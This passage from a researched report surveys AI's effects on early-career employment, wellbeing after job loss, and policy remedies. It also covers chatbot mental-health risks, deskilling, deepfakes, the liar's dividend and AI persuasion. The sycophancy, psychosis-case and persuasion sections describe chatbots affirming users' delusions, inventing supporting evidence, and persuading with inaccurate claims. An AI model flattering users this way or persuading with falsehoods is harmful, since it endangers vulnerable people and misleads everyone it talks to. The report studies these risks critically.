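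Brynjolfsson's team ran a similar check on their own data. Their main regression compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and gives a relative decline of about 18 percentage points for the youngest workers. Adjusting for remote work reduced this only to about 15. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the original estimate to about 9, which was too imprecise to exclude zero at the 5% level. That result is ambiguous, because AI is good at the kind of knowledge people acquire at university. If AI replaces graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

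Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of hiring up to 2025, whereas the payroll study followed employment until June 2026. Lambert and Schindler say their results don't rule out strong effects of AI on the labour market, and the payroll study does not claim to have isolated AI as the cause. The payroll sample also over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. The 19% gap is good evidence that young people's prospects have diverged, but much weaker evidence of how many jobs AI has removed.

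### Unemployment figures and what they miss

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no sign of the jump in unemployment that should have appeared if AI had shut recent graduates out of work altogether. Using the official US household survey for June, July and August 2026, they compared recent graduates with those of earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Recent graduates' unemployment rate was 7.3%, according to Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026), within a range of 6.3% (2022) to 7.8% (2024). Counting people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one added nearly two points, but this broader measure showed no significant increase either.

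This is compatible with the payroll findings. A graduate who would once have become a programmer may take a warehouse job instead, so she counts as employed in both datasets but not in the exposed occupation. She has an income but may have lost the career she trained for. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) notes that 42% of recent US graduates were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, meaning they worked in jobs that don't usually need a degree. Underemployment among graduates was common long before AI, so this figure alone is weak evidence that AI is the cause.

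The economy as a whole shows no sign of mass displacement. The US unemployment rate was 4.1% in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). It slipped to 4.0% in November although employers cut 6,000 jobs, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%*. That cut is effectively no change, because the Bureau treats a monthly change in payrolls as statistically significant only above about 122,000. Unemployment was low partly because the labour force shrank by 178,000 that month.

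Employers added an average of 86,000 jobs a month in 2026 up to October, well above 2025 but about half the rate of 2023 and 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November*. Some of the new jobs came from constructing data centres for AI, which helps electricians and builders more than young marketing graduates.

Starting work during a temporary downturn can reduce earnings for years. In *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession*, Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz (2012) found that Canadian men who left college in a typical recession initially earned about 9% less than they otherwise would have, and took about ten years to catch up. The economy they entered later recovered, but if AI keeps reducing entry-level hiring, each new group of graduates could start behind. Fairlie and Wu warn that people graduating in 2027 and later may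 be affected more than those graduating in 2026.

### Why money explains only part of the harm

Researchers separate the effect of losing income from the effect of losing a role by asking the same people about their lives year after year. Suppose a man rates his life at 7 out of 10 while he has a job and at 6 after losing it. If the ratings of people who lose the same amount of income but keep their jobs fall by only 0.3 points, then income explains 0.3 points of his decline and something else explains the other 0.7, so fully replacing his wages would leave most of the decline in place.

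In *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998) used repeated interviews with German men of working age during the 1980s. Among those who became unemployed, lost income accounted for much less of the fall in life satisfaction than other factors did. Following the same men over time rules out the explanation that gloomy people are more likely to be unemployed, but a man whose life is already getting worse may still lose his job because of it.

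The effect can also outlast the unemployment. In *Unemployment Alters the Set Point for Life Satisfaction*, Lucas and colleagues (2004) followed more than 24,000 people in Germany for up to 15 years. On average, people who lost their jobs only partly regained their earlier satisfaction, even after they found new work.

The psychologist Marie Jahoda argued that, besides pay, a job gives people a structure for their day, contact with others outside the family, a shared purpose, status and regular activity. She had seen people lose these in Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed around 1930. She and her colleagues found that the villagers did less once they had unlimited free time, and that library loans fell by about half. The villagers were also desperately poor, so the study can't show how much of their apathy came from idleness rather than hunger.

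*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports a more recent experiment that separated the effects of work from those of income. The researchers randomly assigned 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither, as a control group. Work improved psychological wellbeing substantially more than cash alone did, and 66% of those who had worked were willing to keep working without pay rather than take a cash payment. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of people who already have jobs with people who don't. However, refugees have few other ways to fill a day, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere.

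Some of the loss comes from other people's expectations. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that unemployed Germans became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement. They still had no job, but society no longer expected them to have one. Using British data, Andrew Clark found in *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) that unemployment hurt people, particularly men, less when more of those around them were also out of work.

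Nearly all of these studies describe people who lost work while most of their neighbours kept it, so they may not show what would happen if AI left millions jobless together. The shame might weaken, and societies might come to respect other ways of being useful. Structure and company would be harder to replace, and in Marienthal people became apathetic even though almost everyone was unemployed. The research supports the claim that income alone won't make up for lost work today, but it doesn't establish that people will always need a job to feel needed.

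### Fear among people who still have jobs

Job insecurity can harm workers even before they lose a job. In *Scarring or Scaring?*, Knabe and Rätzel (2011) concluded that past unemployment continues to make people less satisfied after they return to work mainly because they expect to lose their jobs again. AI could produce the same expectation in people who have never been unemployed. Fortune (2026) reported that a Quinnipiac poll found 81% of Gen Z, the generation now entering work, believe AI will reduce job opportunities, and that a Gallup survey of young Americans found enthusiasm for AI had fallen from 36% to 27% in a year.

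Polls like these record opinions about the economy, and a student may expect fewer jobs in general but still be confident about her own. The evidence on how workers exposed to AI feel is more reassuring, though older. *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025) used German surveys from 2000 to 2020 and found no sign that workers in more exposed occupations had suffered worse mental health or lower life satisfaction, and their physical health improved slightly. When exposure was measured by workers' own reports of how much AI they encountered, the study found small declines in life and job satisfaction.

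The data end before ChatGPT's release, when AI mostly sorted and predicted things. Germany also has strong worker protections. The study is good evidence that working alongside AI does not automatically harm people, but it doesn't show how a junior copywriter felt in 2026.

### Where safety nets are thin

Workers in poorer countries are less exposed to AI but have less protection from it. The International Labour Organization estimated in *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025) that 34% of employment in high-income countries is in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, compared with 11% in low-income countries. Language models can do little of the work in farming or street trading. But the exposed jobs, such as clerical posts and call-centre work for foreign customers, are often among the better ones. One such salary may support several relatives, who would all lose security if it disappeared.

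Few of them could fall back on the state. The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* found that just over half of the world's people had at least one kind of social protection, but fewer than one in ten did in low-income countries. Only about one unemployed person in six worldwide received unemployment benefit. Losing a job would therefore mean a few unpleasant months for a German clerk, but it can mean hunger for a clerk without savings in a poorer country, where it sooner threatens what Owen calls the vital core.

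There is much less evidence on whether AI has already put people out of work in these countries. *The Capability Transfer* cites ILO figures showing that youth unemployment has risen since 2023 in eight of eleven world subregions, but these figures can't separate AI's effect from those of weak growth, trade disputes or a growing young population. Not everyone in poorer countries sees AI as a threat. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries, described in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), 74% of Nigerian respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. The Nigerians may be right, since a cheap tutor or adviser is worth more where human ones are scarce, but anyone who loses work to AI will still need an income.

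### Policies that replace income, work or both

Governments can intervene at several stages when automation threatens a household's income. Income support is a late intervention, made after the wage is lost, and it brings some relief beyond the money. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept if they found work. Recipients who answered a later survey rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 in a control group. Most people in both groups did not respond, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

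A larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years. Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that stress and access to food clearly improved during the first year, but the improvements then faded. McGuire, Kaiser and Bach-Mortensen (2022) combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries and found a small improvement in wellbeing about two years later. Cash protects people from hunger and eviction, which may be the most urgent need, but these results give little reason to expect it to make up for the loss of a role.

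Retraining acts earlier, by moving people into work where they are still needed. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) reviewed more than 200 studies of programmes for the unemployed. The average effect on employment was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two or three years after the programme, especially for programmes that taught skills. That is useful if the new occupation still exists by then. Retraining also helps less if employers have stopped hiring beginners. Juniors would still need somewhere to practise, whether in apprenticeships or in government-subsidised supervised posts.

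The right remedy depends on the cause. If remote work is the main reason firms avoid hiring junior workers, better supervision and more days in the office could solve much of the problem. Lambert and Schindler consider that a reason for optimism, and say that more dramatic policies would be needed if AI is the main cause.

One such policy is a job guarantee. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a job to every long-term unemployed person in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that contains Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal*, drew lots to decide who would start first and compared the two groups. Participants gained income and security, as well as structure for their time, social contact and a sense of collective purpose. Only about 60 people took part, and it would be much harder to offer millions of people work they consider worthwhile.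 Still, the study is some of the most direct evidence that a policy can restore most of what Jahoda thought a job provides.

Shared ownership addresses the possibility that wages shrink as a share of the economy while profits grow. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the payments did not reduce employment overall, although more people worked part-time. A fund that owned shares in AI companies could also pay dividends, which would rise with automation even as wages fell. People would then depend on whoever controlled the payments, as Kulveit and colleagues warned about taxes on AI profits. Legal ownership of the shares would give people a stronger claim than a benefit that parliament can cut, but it would not by itself replace the activity that work provides.

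If technology leaves far less work for people to do, sharing it out might preserve their sense of being needed. *A Shorter Working Week for Everyone* (Kamerāde et al., 2019) followed more than 70,000 people in the UK and found that those who moved from unemployment into paid work had better mental health, even if they worked eight hours a week or less. Longer hours brought little further benefit. People who find jobs may differ from those who don't in ways the survey didn't measure, and eight hours' pay won't support a family. But if the finding holds, a society could give many people a role by dividing the remaining hours among them, and use dividends or benefits to make up the difference in pay.

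## Mental health, skills and personal autonomy

AI can affect people's security through their mental health, skills and autonomy as well as through their jobs. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations scientific panel on AI, and many ask it for comfort and advice as well as facts. A chatbot that agrees too readily may strengthen a user's false belief. One that keeps a lonely person company may replace friends, and a tool that does a task well may leave its users unable to do it themselves. All of these effects could weaken personal autonomy, the ability to form one's own judgements and act on them. In some trials, however, similar systems have relieved depression or helped students learn.

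### Chatbots that agree too readily

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to endorse what its user believes or has done, whether or not the user is right. It arises partly because developers train their models using people's ratings of individual replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them.

Suppose a man who has hardly slept for a week tells a chatbot that his neighbours are signalling to each other with their porch lights. A friend would probably doubt it and tell him to get some rest. A sycophantic chatbot calls him observant and lists reasons the neighbours might be signalling. He returns the next night more certain, and the chatbot's new replies build on the earlier conversation, including the reasons it gave him. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, calls this an "amplification spiral", a term it takes from Augustin and colleagues.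 *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the danger arises when a vulnerable user encounters both sycophancy and hallucination, a model's tendency to present false statements as fact. The chatbot can then invent evidence for the user's belief as well as approve of it.

Chatbots that agree with users may also affect people who have no delusions. In a live experiment, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) randomly assigned 800 people to one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The agreeable version made people less willing to act for the benefit of others and more inclined to depend on the AI.

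Random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that a chatbot's attitude influences people, at least in what they say they intend to do soon afterwards. But it compared an agreeable chatbot with one that criticised everyone, so it can't show how flattery compares with neutral advice. The agreeable chatbot was fairly realistic, since leading commercial models of the time endorsed users' actions at similar rates.

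### Documented cases and how common they are

In July 2026 the United Nations panel reported a link between sycophantic AI and several severe mental health incidents, "including documented deaths". In its more detailed chapter, the panel says that court cases allege that people died because chatbots failed to respond properly to suicidal thoughts. Whether chatbots caused the deaths is still in dispute in those cases.

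Doctors have described individual patients in more detail. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents had found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had gone a week without sleep, so the chatbot was not the only possible cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with drug-induced mania whose chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Such cases show that a chatbot can affirm a delusion, but they can't establish whether the patient would have become just as ill without it.

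The best estimate of how often doctors see this comes from a large medical centre in Tennessee. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients (0.013%) whose chatbot use had worsened their psychosis. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and seemed to have triggered symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, so people may be particularly vulnerable early in the illness.

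The true number is probably higher, because the search could find only cases in which a clinician had asked about AI and recorded the answer. The search also covered only one institution. Twenty-four of the 28 cases date from after the May 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model with documented sycophancy. But chatbot use was growing during the same period, so the timing alone doesn't show that GPT-4o contributed. Bergson and colleagues also cite simulations in which a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Instant, was more likely to challenge delusional ideas.

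OpenAI published a larger figure in October 2025, saying that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, or 700 per million, showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. This figure counts people who may be ill, whatever the cause. Several people in every thousand have a psychotic disorder in any given year, so some users would show signs of one in their messages even if chatbots had no effect on them. Neither figure measures how much psychosis chatbots cause. To find that out, researchers would need to follow similar people with different levels of chatbot use and read their conversations.

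Chatbots can also treat mental illness. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a program called Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used it for four weeks while the others waited. Symptoms of depression fell by about 51% on average among those who used it, much more than in the waiting group. The researchers had trained Therabot on dialogues written with clinical experts, and staff monitored its messages and could step in. The trial is good evidence that a specialised, supervised chatbot can help people who would otherwise get no treatment. It doesn't show that a general chatbot is safe to use without supervision, or that Therabot is as good as a human therapist.

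### Companionship and human contact

A companion chatbot could supplement human contact or displace it. An hour with one may replace an hour of television or a phone call to a sister. Practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot might give a shy person the confidence to have it, but a companion that is always available and requires nothing in return could make human relationships seem like hard work.

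*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people.

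People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for how they were at the start. At average levels of use, people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, but this advantage faded among heavy users. People assigned to have personal conversations were slightly lonelier than those who could choose any subject, but less dependent on the chatbot.

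The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, so the finding about heavy use does not show that heavy use was the cause. A woman whose closest friend moves away in the second week, for example, may talk to the chatbot more because she is lonely. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so a holiday or a change in the weather could explain the small average changes. Most people used it for only about five minutes a day, so the trial is better evidence about short daily chats than about long evening conversations.

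*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger British experiment in which 2,028 adults talked to an AI model every weekday for four weeks. A comparison group of 1,506 had only one conversation. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking.

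In the first conversation, people found the warmer versions of the chatbot about 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People with warm versions were also about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their sadness grew over the month. They were enjoying the chatbot less while becoming more attached to it. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Training a model on people's first impressions is also a problem because these overstate how much people will like its warmth a month later.

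Attachment to AI companions is not necessarily harmful, and not every trial has found it to be strong. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The trial found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. With so few participants, the trial could have missed a small effect.

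Longer-term evidence comes from people who had already chosen to use AI companions. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, then 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing.

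The estimated effect of chatbot use on wellbeing through lost contact was small. Someone whose chatbot use was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of contact went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. A standard deviation is a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Multiplying the two figures gives a difference in wellbeing of only about 0.02 standard deviations. The effect would have to be much larger, or concentrated among a few heavy users, to change people's lives noticeably.

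Chatbots may not have caused even this small effect on wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside the chatbot use and wellbeing they compared it with. People who were becoming unhappy may have withdrawn from their friends first and turned to chatbots afterwards. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not return, and the most intensive users were among the least likely to do so. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction can't fully account for what happened to the people who left.

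The trials therefore give little support to the idea that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes people isolated or cures loneliness, although the United Nations panel says that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human interaction does. The more serious possibility is that some people spend hours a day with a chatbot companion for years, and no experiment has tested that. Zhang and colleagues point out that this would affect others too, because a man who stops calling his friends leaves them with less company.

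### Skills that people stop using

People also lose abilities they no longer practise. A tool that reliably marks suspicious spots on a screen gives a doctor less reason to search the rest of it. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the image when AI helped them find growths in the bowel. Doctors who search less carefully every day may become worse at searching without the tool and at noticing what it misses.

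The best-known evidence that using AI may erode professional skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025, *Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the centres introduced AI with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

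A fall of six percentage points in the adenoma detection rate matters because doctors who find more adenomas have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer. But the margin of error was wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study also did not randomly assign patients to examination without AI, so the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI.

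A Norwegian trial has since produced a more reassuring result. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 mm or more.

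| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group's performance from before the AI was introduced to after it was removed. The doctors apparently suffered no lasting loss of skill, but they hadn't learned much from the AI either.

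Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors have to search for themselves again. But their trial was too small to rule out a substantial loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error allows a fall from about 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

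A hypothetical example shows why a decline in doctors' unaided skill would be hard to notice. A hospital has 1,000 patients with a growth, and its AI marks 900 of them. The doctors can find 60% of growths unaided, so they spot 60 of the 100 the AI misses, and the hospital finds 960 in all. If their unaided skill falls to 40%, the hospital still finds 940, far more than the 600 that skilled doctors would find without AI. But when the AI fails, the hospital finds only 400.

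### Help with learning, and help that replaces it

Using AI can prevent students from acquiring a skill in the first place. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey practise mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than students who never had it, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Many had asked the chatbot for answers and skipped the work that would have taught them the method.

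Another group used a version that gave hints designed by teachers instead of complete answers. These students did even better in practice and roughly as well as the control group in the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm but didn't clearly improve what the students could do alone.

Other AI tutors have done better. For *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) taught 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with an AI tutor and another in a well-designed class. The students learned more than twice as much from the tutor, in less time. The instructors had written detailed guidance for the AI to take students through one step at a time. The tests came soon after the lessons and the students were unusually able, so the result is weak evidence of how much they would remember a year later or how well other students would do.

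These experiments used older models, but a more capable model doesn't remove the problem, since students can still copy a correct answer without thinking. Whether they have to think matters more than how capable the model is. The same is true at work. Junior staff used to learn to recognise mistakes by making and correcting their own, but firms now hesitate to hire them.

### When dependence threatens human security

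People can rely on AI without harm, as they rely on doctors and pilots, but this reliance becomes a human security problem when it is widespread, hard to reverse and leaves people unable to cope if the system fails or its owner withdraws it.

Many people already use AI for emotional support. Kirk and colleagues surveyed UK adults before their experiment and found that 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Some 4%, or roughly two million people, did so every day. Such use may be more common among the young, since Aquilina cites a survey of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 in which 25% had used chatbots for mental health support. But many of these people could stop without difficulty. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, the average score for emotional dependence after a week was only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

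Some evidence also suggests that people can reverse their dependence. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, and the Norwegian doctors worked about as well without AI as they had before. Reversal would be harder for a generation of doctors who had never learned to search unaided, especially after the colleagues who could teach them had retired. The hospital might need years to train them.

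Little is known about how people cope when an AI companion disappears. In the British experiment, sadness at the end of conversations rose most in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. This is a sign of attachment, but it falls well short of showing that they couldn't cope. A sudden withdrawal could still do more harm than the loss of one friend, because when a company closes a service or changes its model, all its users are affected on the same day and may all seek human help at once.

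The danger is greatest where human help is scarce. In a district with no therapist, a chatbot may be the only support a depressed person has, and if the company withdraws it, that person has nowhere else to go. A government that relies on such a service could require the provider to give notice before withdrawing it, and could keep enough trained people to take over the most urgent cases. Hospitals could also run drills without AI, which would test their resilience and keep doctors' skills in use.

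## Public information, trust and political power

People can defend their basic rights, and so their political security, only if they can hold officials to account. Someone has to find out what an official did, enough people have to believe it, and a court, parliament or electorate has to act. AI could weaken each part of this process. Forged recordings and persuasive chatbots make it harder for people to agree on what happened. Cheap surveillance makes it more dangerous to investigate or protest, and automation can make rulers depend less on staff who might refuse an order.

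Voice cloning can cast doubt on real evidence even when nobody uses it, because people know that a recording could be fake. Suppose a reporter publishes a genuine recording of a mayor asking a builder for a bribe, and the mayor says his opponents cloned his voice. His critics believe the recording, his supporters believe him, and many other residents give up trying to decide. The council waits months for an expert report, and the mayor keeps his job.

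### How far synthetic media deceive people

A deepfake is an image, recording or video that someone has made or altered with AI to seem real. The United Nations panel cites researchers who identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024.

Early experiments suggested that deepfakes were no worse than older kinds of forgery. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes two experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 respondents. Deepfake videos made viewers think less of the politician depicted, but so did other fake news and ordinary attack advertisements. Deepfakes have become far more realistic since then, so these results are weak evidence of how convincing a video from 2026 would be.

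A fake can also do harm when few people believe it. In an experiment with 802 people, *Beyond Credibility* found that a deepfake of a politician with low credibility still left viewers with a false belief and a worse opinion of the politician. The damage may not last. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which viewers' negative feelings had largely faded within a week. Fact-checks made those viewers less likely to think the videos were real, but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations.

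*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports that warning people about a deepfake video strongly affected whether they thought it was fake, but had a much smaller effect on whether they thought its information was reliable. Some people apparently accept that a video is forged and still treat it as some evidence of what happened.

Outside the laboratory, people often judge a recording by who shares it. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions to a cloned recording of Sudan's army chief, which an Israeli news presenter had posted on X during the country's civil war. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82% expressed distrust and 9% trust. Only about 10% of the themes in the distrustful comments concerned AI, while 37% concerned the source's reputation or motives. Their suspicion was correct, but most of their reasons would have led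 them to reject a genuine recording from the same presenter. Popular comments on X are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion.

### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a guilty person gains when real evidence can be dismissed as fake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats it as a matter of probability. Suppose 100 damaging recordings of politicians are circulating, 90 genuine and 10 forged, and voters can't tell them apart. A sensible voter would be 90% confident that any one of them is genuine. If forgers add another 80, she should be only 50% confident, although the genuine recordings haven't changed. Her confidence depends on how many forgeries she thinks exist, so a dishonest politician can gain just by exaggerating the number.

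*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) is the largest test of whether politicians benefit from falsely dismissing real scandals as fake. It reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned about a real scandal from either a written report or a video. Some then read a statement in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation or the video a deepfake. The statement either stressed that nobody could know what was true any more or blamed the politician's opponents.

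After written reports, the first kind of claim raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21. In one experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Claims that a video was fake mostly failed to raise support. Blaming opponents after a video raised support by 0.14 standard deviations in one experiment but did not work in the other.

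These results only partly support the fear that AI lets guilty people escape blame. The false claims worked better than silence or an apology, but a plain denial may work about as well, so some of the benefit probably comes from simply denying the scandal. The claims also worked best against text, which people could fabricate long before AI. They may work better against video now than they did in these experiments, the last of which took place in November 2022, before realistic AI video was widely available.

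A more recent experiment did find a benefit from falsely calling a video a deepfake. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed people footage of a politician in a potentially scandalous incident, followed by either an apology or a false claim that the footage was a deepfake. People who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability higher than those who read the apology. But an apology admits the incident, so this doesn't show that the false claim would have done better than saying nothing.

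Politicians who dismiss real recordings as AI-generated are not always believed. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, but investigations found it authentic. Mohamed found that 91% of 105 popular comments expressed distrust of his statement. Many commenters pointed to overlapping voices, local slang and inside jokes that they thought AI could not yet imitate. This argument becomes weaker as AI gets better at imitating such details.

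A false accusation of forgery can also have serious consequences even if most people eventually reject it. Schiff and colleagues cite a video showing Gabon's president in good health. An allegation that it was a deepfake helped set off a failed military coup. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that a claim of forgery can help the defence in a war-crimes trial even if it doesn't persuade the judges. A commander who says someone cloned his voice may force prosecutors to spend time and money proving otherwise.

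Camera makers could reduce the dividend by attaching a digital signature to recordings that a forger cannot copy. Suppose 80 of the original 90 genuine recordings carry one. Voters can trust those 80, but half of the 20 unsigned recordings are now forgeries, so a genuine unsigned recording becomes less credible than before. That would hurt a witness with an old phone, or a whistleblower who removes the signature to stay anonymous. Training people to recognise fakes avoids this problem if it doesn't also make them doubt real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that some kinds of training improved people's ability to tell real images from fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them doubt the real ones.

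It is less clear whether fakes damage trust more generally. Schiff and colleagues found no consistent fall in trust in the media after the false claims used in their experiments, but *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review, cites research in which seeing a deepfake made people trust news less. These experiments tested only brief exposure, so they do not show what happens to people who hear for ten years that nothing they see is reliable.

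### AI against expert persuaders

AI can also influence people through ordinary conversation, without forging anything. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared leading AI models with several groups of people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

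| Human persuaders | Points they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics themselves, prepared for about eight hours and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but did not clearly make them more persuasive.

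The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per message and replied almost immediately, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the AI was limited to roughly human speed and length, it lost its lead over the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

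The AI also persuaded people to give money. In another experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

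Telling people that AI wrote a message may not protect them from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which such labels did not change how persuasive policy messages were, even though most participants believed the labels. Restricting access to the leading models may not help much either. The United Nations panel reports that developers can adjust small, freely available models to be as persuasive as the leading ones.

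### Why an experiment may not predict an election

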